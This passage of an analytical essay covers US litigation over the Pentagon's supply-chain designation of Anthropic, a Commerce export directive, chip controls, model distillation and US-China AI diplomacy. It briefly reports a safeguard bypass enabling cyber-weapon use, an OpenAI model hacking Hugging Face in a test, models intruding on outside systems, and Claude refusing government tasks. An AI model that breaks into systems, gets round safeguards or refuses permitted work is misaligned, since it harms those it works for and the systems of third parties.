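None of these covers the rest of a contractor's business. A company that builds missile software might have to keep Claude out of the missile, but it could still use Claude for its own accounts, sell it to other customers or invest in Anthropic. Bridgeman contrasted § 3252 with section 889 of the defence act for 2019, which barred the government from dealing with companies that merely use certain Chinese telecoms equipment. Section 889 showed that Congress knew how to write a broad ban, which it had not done in § 3252.

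This part of her argument has held up well. Lin also found nothing in § 3252 that lets the secretary make all defence contractors stop working with a company, and ruled that Hegseth had exceeded his authority. In court, the government described the formal designation as excluding Anthropic from purchases for national security systems, a far narrower exclusion than the one announced on X.

### Pretext, speech and punishment

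In Just Security's *The War on Anthropic*, Harold Koh, Bruce Swartz, Gupta and Worthington went further, rejecting both § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which includes the Pentagon's second legal basis, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. But they quoted only § 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The 2018 act is worded differently, and that difference later decided a case.

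Koh and his co-authors considered the security rationale a pretext. The secretary is supposed to assess a risk and consult before acting, but Hegseth announced the result on social media first. The Pentagon also reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran the next day. Koh and his co-authors wrote that the required process "never took place", which is a slight overstatement because the government's record contains a written determination and letters to Congress. But Lin found nothing in the record about what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered, and the government conceded procedural errors.

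Koh and his co-authors made two constitutional arguments. The first was that the First Amendment lets the government turn down a supplier's conditions, but not punish the supplier for the views behind them or press others to shun it. The second concerned bills of attainder, laws that declare a named person guilty and punish them without a trial. The Constitution forbids Congress to pass such laws, and they reasoned that if Congress and the president cannot do this together, the president cannot do it alone.

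The free-speech argument became the centre of both lawsuits. The attainder argument is more original but remains largely untested, because Anthropic did not include it among the five claims in its California complaint. The only claim Anthropic lost outright was that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Lin rejected that claim under *Dalton v. Specter*, a 1994 case in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

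A later article, Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, tackled a problem that the others had mostly passed over: how far judges should trust the executive on security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court accepted the president's security reasons for restricting entry to the country with little scrutiny. A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, it refused to accept the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, which it thought "contrived". The article's author would have judges ask three questions:

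1. Is the action an operational judgment, such as which software to use, or a legal sanction?
2. Does the security rationale fit the consequence?
3. Does the record support the rationale or contradict it?

One objection is that judges are bad at assessing threats, and that political opponents can always allege bad faith. The author answers that judges should still defer on matters such as access to classified information. When reviewing sanctions, they would only compare the official reason with the record, as they do in other cases.

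### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to be filed only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The two laws at issue are similar but differ in several ways that mattered.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
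| Scope | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Notice to the company | No advance notice in the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which officials may delay in urgent cases |
| Outcome | Lin ruled for Anthropic, 27 August | D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, 25 September |

Lin found that Anthropic did not meet § 3252's definition. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government retreated from Michael's claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving its lack of trust in the company as its only argument. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before such a broad exclusion.

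On free speech, the government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this. Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised its work, and nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude in advance whatever its contract said, so accepting the term would not have removed the alleged danger. Hegseth's ultimatum gives the government's argument some support, since it demanded that Anthropic agree to a contract term, not that it stay silent.

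In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority also found no breach of due process, because the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

The majority read "manipulate" in the statute to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with no bad motive required. For the majority, "what Anthropic does" mattered, not why, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority noted that these had more than once stopped Claude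 from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed.

Lin had given similar incidents much less weight. When Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

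Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting on the meaning of the statute, argued that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who subvert systems through deception, not suppliers who openly state their terms. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. The text offers some support for her reading because "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, but Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in that list, which favours Katsas. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

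These differences in wording explain part of the split, as AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* had noted of the courts' earlier rulings. But the courts disagreed about the First Amendment because they read the Pentagon's motives differently and differed on how far to defer to it. Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on security, but thought its record too thin to justify much. The D.C. Circuit had shown that it was inclined to defer in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war.

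The journal's three questions work better for the first case than the second. A ban on all commercial dealings is plainly a sanction, and it doesn't fit a law about the integrity of sensitive systems. Under § 4713, though, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier only from its own contracts and from subcontracts for its work, which looks much more like choosing software. The first question then favours deference, but a judge applying the third would still have to account for Michael's friendly email and the six months of continued use. The author does not say what judges should do when the answers conflict.

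### The government's case and what is left to decide

The government has a stronger argument than Hegseth's post on X suggests. Lawfare reported that the government told Lin that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), stressing the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Another Lawfare analysis accepted that there were some real reliability concerns with Claude but concluded that the designation went beyond the statute.

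At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Katsas seemed to treat that opacity as a reason to let the Pentagon act on its doubts, whereas Deeks sees it as a reason to check what agencies do with AI.

Testing could narrow the disagreement. Suzanne Nossel and Evelyn Aswad wrote for the journal in September and October 2026 about what independent testing of frontier models would need. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test each new Claude model before use, giving it realistic prompts and comparing its behaviour with other baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why they would miss hidden biases. They might, because a refusal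 that occurs only in a rare wartime situation is hard to find in advance, but that would be true of other companies' models too.

Several of the journal's authors also took part in the litigation. Koh and Swartz were among the lawyers on a brief by former national-security officials supporting Anthropic, and Toomey worked on another for the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Lin's account of § 3252 closely resembles Bridgeman's but does not cite the journal. Other lawyers read the law similarly, so the resemblance is weak evidence of the journal's influence.

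For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under § 4713, but Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business with defence contractors. The company had feared losing between half and all of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026 sales. Anthropic received a separate export directive in June 2026.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full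 court adopts Henderson's reading, § 4713 will again require something like hostile intent. If it lets the ruling stand, a supplier's openly stated conditions can be enough to exclude it, even if no adversary or sabotage is involved.

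## Export controls, competition with China and international law

The Pentagon's power over a supplier such as Anthropic is limited to its own contracts. Export-control law reaches much further, because it governs what a company may send to foreign customers and what it may show to foreign staff in its own offices. The main US export-control statute for commercial technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department applies through regulations.

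### What the government can control

An exporter has to ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Commerce Department lists sensitive items by technical thresholds and specifies which destinations they need a licence for. It reviews applications under a stated policy, such as a presumption of refusal or a case-by-case judgment.

The main threshold for AI chips is based on total processing performance, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, far above the limit of 4,800 that Commerce set in 2023 for China and some other countries. Nvidia's H20 scores about 2,400, and Nvidia sold it in China without a licence until April 2025, when Commerce sent the company an "is informed"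 letter. Commerce uses these letters to notify a single company that it needs a licence for a stated activity. They take effect at once, without public consultation.

Chips are the simplest case. The law is much less settled for a model that a foreigner uses over the internet.

| What crosses the border | Why it matters | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Developers need them to train and run large models | Licence required for China and some other countries |
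| Chipmaking equipment | It lets a country produce its own chips | Licence required for many tools, but other countries make some of the most important ones |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy | Commerce dropped a rule on the largest closed models; published weights are generally outside its regulations |
| Access to a hosted model | The user gets answers while the weights stay on the company's servers | Doubtful that this is an "export" |
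| Model outputs | An answer may contain controlled technical information | Arguably controlled "technology" |

### Selling chips to China and the Gulf

In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the administration's argument that the United States should sell China enough chips, though not the best ones, for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese programmers would then keep writing software for Nvidia's products, and Huawei would earn less to spend on a rival. The industry also has a lot of money at stake. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, Intel, Qualcomm and two other chipmakers earned more in China than at home, and their trade association warned that controls could hurt American firms without making the country safer.

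Janet Egan argued in Just Security in September 2025 that selling chips to China would not keep it dependent on them. Beijing's actions that summer support her argument. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in its H20 chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, which suggests that the government did not want to depend on a foreign supplier. A country that plans to switch to domestic chips can still use imported ones while it develops its own.

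On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100, so it is more than six times as fast as the H20 by Commerce's measure. A week later Michael Schiffer wrote in the journal that Trump's chip strategy needed "recalibration". In January 2026 Commerce wrote the change into its rules, replacing a presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review.

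The argument against these sales is strongest if a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese developers back. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says this is true of startups at least, and attributes the shortage to export controls and limited capital. But AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* describes a Chinese model from June 2026 that may match Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese-made chips. If that is right, chip controls cannot stop China from producing a dangerous model, though they could still limit how many such models it trains and how many people can use them.

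Controls on chipmaking equipment affect whether China can make replacements for the chips it cannot buy. These controls require foreign cooperation because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Japanese companies supply other essential tools. A ban by the United States alone would mostly redirect orders to foreign suppliers. Sylvia Chen and Peter Tozzi wrote about this subject for the journal in "It Takes More Than Two to Tango" in July 2026.

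In the Gulf deals, the administration applied its argument for chip sales to friendlier buyers. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a vast AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia made separate agreements with American chip companies. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy asked in the journal that June what should come next. Much depends on the licence conditions. Chips in the Gulf could serve Chinese customers remotely or end up in China, and a large enough campus would put part of America's computing capacity under another government's control. But refusing to sell the chips would leave an opening for Huawei.

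Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 showed that physical danger had also become part of the calculation. In June Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil wrote that it was not too late to fix the administration's programme for exporting American AI. In August Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Andrew Leber described the administration as throwing Gulf AI "a lifeline".

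### Open models and controlled answers

The Biden administration tried to control exports of AI model weights as well as chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but did not cover models whose developers had published the weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

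Claudia Wilson and Emmie Hine opposed extending export controls to open models in February 2025, a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong one. They argued that such controls would not win the AI race. Their case is stronger now because the best open models come from China, and a US rule on American releases would not apply to them. But publication is irreversible, which is a problem for their position. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the government can keep it from foreigners only before the developer posts the weights.

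In December 2025 Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argued that export-control agencies need to pay attention to the answers AI models give. The Commerce Department's regulations define "technology" as information necessary for, among other things, developing or using a controlled item. Emailing such information abroad can be an export, and a chatbot giving it to a foreign user looks similar. The user need not be abroad, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to their home country, unless they are a permanent resident.

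The comparison is sensible but hard to turn into a workable duty. An engineer can check one drawing before sending it, whereas an AI company would have to check millions of answers that nobody has read, for users whose nationality it usually does not know.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable models. The company said the letter told it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

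The government did not publish the letter. Three days later, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, former State Department legal adviser Brian Egan suggested that the letter's most likely legal basis was the 2018 act, because Lutnick had reportedly issued the letter. The act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip shipments to particular Chinese buyers, but Egan wrote that one covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

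Officials and reporters cited concerns about hacking. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable. He said Anthropic then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

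These grounds do not fit well with the power Brian Egan described. A tool for breaking into computers is not obviously a weapon of mass destruction. Commerce can send similar letters about some military and intelligence uses, but those rules mostly concern a listed group of countries and would not easily cover a Canadian accountant, for example.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a Lawfare article from the same day, found the authority "facially plausible" and the facts murky. He thought it mattered a great deal what exactly Commerce meant to control:

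- **Weights** fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly have kept Anthropic's foreign employees from the model, including some of the people needed to repair it.
- **Dangerous outputs** arguably count as technology. Banning all foreign use to stop some answers makes sense only if the company's filters do not work, which was the point in dispute.
- **Remote use** is the weakest ground. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to change that.

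Rozenshtein's reading is the more useful of the two because it shows that the letter could be partly lawful and still go too far. Brian Egan was more concerned about secrecy. He wanted Commerce to explain the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models faced the same treatment. Without that explanation, outsiders could not rule out that the government was punishing a company it had already designated a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made this harder to rule out when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

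The directive also had drawbacks, whether or not it was legal. According to an article in Lawfare, up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading US labs are foreign-born, and customers abroad would respond to such bans by choosing Chinese and open models. Singapore has already built its national model on Alibaba's Qwen.

The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, after eighteen days. It remains unclear whether letting a foreign national query an American AI model counts as an export.

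### Distillation and Chinese models

Chinese developers can learn from American models without obtaining the chips or the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often do this lawfully with their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms, often through disguised accounts.

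In March 2026, Khawam argued in Just Security for penalising Chinese companies that distil American models. He cited evidence from 2024, when Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, and said company disclosures from February 2026 documented the practice on an industrial scale. In May, his Just Security article *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reviewed the government's first steps. On 22 April, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require assessments of such attacks and a published list of those responsible, and authorise sanctions on them. The next day, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, the White House blamed foreign entities for distilling American models.

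Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, tested this approach. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than American rivals. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. US officials immediately accused the company of distilling Fable 5, which it denied. In Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Mark MacCarthy quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that Fable 5 had probably appeared too late to matter. Moonshot may still have distilled older models, but Lambert's view is a reason not to impose sanctions based only on an official's first statement.

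MacCarthy thought using national-security powers to protect a company's intellectual property was an abuse. A company with a complaint could take it to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. To address safety risks, he wanted the government to test every sufficiently capable model, whatever its origin, for loss of human control and for help with hacking or biological weapons. Models that failed would not be allowed into the US market. China could hardly object in principle, since it screens models for political content before their public release.

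Daniel Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published by Just Security, also calls for testing, but its policy is designed for Chinese models in particular. It stresses that Kimi K3 combined strong coding ability, low cost and open weights with a lack of guardrails. Remler and MacCarthy therefore disagree mainly about whether a model's nationality is itself a reason for restrictions. Nationality can justify restrictions on a government network or a power grid, where a hidden flaw would help a hostile state, but it is a poor reason to stop a small company from running a model on its own computers. MacCarthy gives an example of the harm a ban could do. When an OpenAI model hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, an American model refused to help analyse the attack, so the defenders used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 instead.

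Open weights are a problem for both proposals. A user can download a model that has passed its tests and then strip out the safeguards. A regulator can later order companies to stop using the model, but cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

US policy is now uneven. The Commerce Department controls chips and equipment through published rules, though it has loosened those on chips. It appears to have no general licence requirement for American models, but has shown that it will restrict one by private letter. For Chinese models, officials have considered measures ranging from a ban on government use to emergency economic powers, and even "export controls" on what Americans import, an idea MacCarthy understandably called puzzling.

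### International law on AI outside war

National controls cannot do much about a model that anyone can download or an AI agent that crosses borders by itself. In October 2023, Simon Chesterman explained why international rules were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Power over AI had moved to private companies, governments feared driving innovation elsewhere, and global institutions were bad at solving collective problems. He called it a tragedy that those with the most leverage over AI had the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. This still describes many governments well, but it fits the companies less well than it did, because Anthropic's chief executive proposed in June 2026 that the government be able to block the release of a dangerous model. Days later, the government took a similar step against Anthropic.

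Talita Dias was more hopeful about existing rules. In October 2025 she wrote about using international law, non-binding norms and accountability mechanisms to govern AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A state is responsible for the actions of its own agencies and of private actors it instructs or controls. A government that sends an AI agent to sabotage a foreign hospital therefore breaks the law, as it would if it sent a person.

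A company's agent that goes astray is a harder case because no state directed it. The most relevant rule is the duty of due diligence, which the International Court of Justice stated in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case: a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Several governments, including the United States, have questioned whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. The duty also applies only when the state knows about the violation, and the developer itself may not know in time. According to MacCarthy, OpenAI and Anthropic did not learn that their models had broken into outside systems until days or weeks afterwards. A government is unlikely to know before the developer does, so existing law does little unless states first require companies to monitor their agents and report such incidents.

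In September 2026, Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton urged international lawyers to act, in an article on how to answer what they called AI leaders' "wakeup call". MacCarthy suggested one possible institution, a neutral international agency whose safety tests all governments would accept. American politics is an obstacle to any such institution. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an administration that attacks multinational efforts on bias and privacy but still recognises catastrophic risks. That leaves more room for a narrow agreement with China than for a broad treaty.

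### Would China use a slowdown to win?

In Just Security's *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026), Ben Vagle argued that the usual objection to slowing down American AI, that China would take the lead, misreads Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although it was well behind.

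Spending figures support Vagle's argument. Brookings reports that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. It also puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones. But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that a gap once estimated at 12 to 14 months has shrunk to two or three. On that estimate, China could overtake the United States during a six-month American pause if it kept up its pace. It might not, though, because a follower that distils the leader's models would also slow down when the leader did. The argument is therefore stronger for a short delay than for a long unilateral halt.

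A mutual slowdown would avoid this problem. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that restraint by both countries is the rational choice for each. Whether this is right depends on how each government ranks four outcomes. The numbers below only illustrate two standard games, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
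|---|---|---|
| It races while the other holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 4. The stag hunt changes only the payoff for racing alone, which falls below the payoff for mutual restraint if a country thinks that racing alone could end in a disaster that also hits itself. Each country then does best by doing what the other does.

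Which of these happens depends on how confident each country is that the other will hold back. If a country in the stag hunt puts the probability that the other will hold back at *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. Wagman (2026) likewise argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

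In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that cheats undetected gets 5 instead of 4, so the agreement collapses. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, early enough that both sides go back to racing, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d*, which is less than 4 once *d* is above one-third. In the stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word, but without inspections each may doubt the other and race out of fear.

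Other models are less encouraging. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the think tank RAND, starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the two countries, in which mutual cooperation produces the most growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that if disaster is very unlikely and the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing, both sides would rather race than pause together. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore depends on leaders taking the danger seriously, and it is uncertain how seriously either government takes it.

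The two countries may also value restraint differently. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. In the stag hunt above, suppose being frozen in second place cuts the value of mutual restraint for China from 4 to 2.5. China would then prefer to race alone, which is worth 3. A trade penalty that lowered both of China's racing payoffs by 1 would make restraint worthwhile again, provided the threat was credible and China did not retaliate.

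In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. NIPP, a US defence-policy institute, doubts that arms control suits AI at all, because missiles can be counted and capped but AI is a general-purpose technology with no obvious unit to count. NIPP also expects China to speed up while others slow down, and compares this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles.

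Auditing a process partly answers the first objection, because inspectors could check large data centres, records of training runs and safety tests before release without counting "AIs". They would have much more trouble detecting a secret project spread over many small sites, or a better algorithm that needs fewer chips. Chip controls also matter, because inspectors can more easily account for computing power when few companies make the chips and sellers record where they go.

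Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and each side's intentions could hamper the talks. In mid-September, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country still saw the other as the problem.
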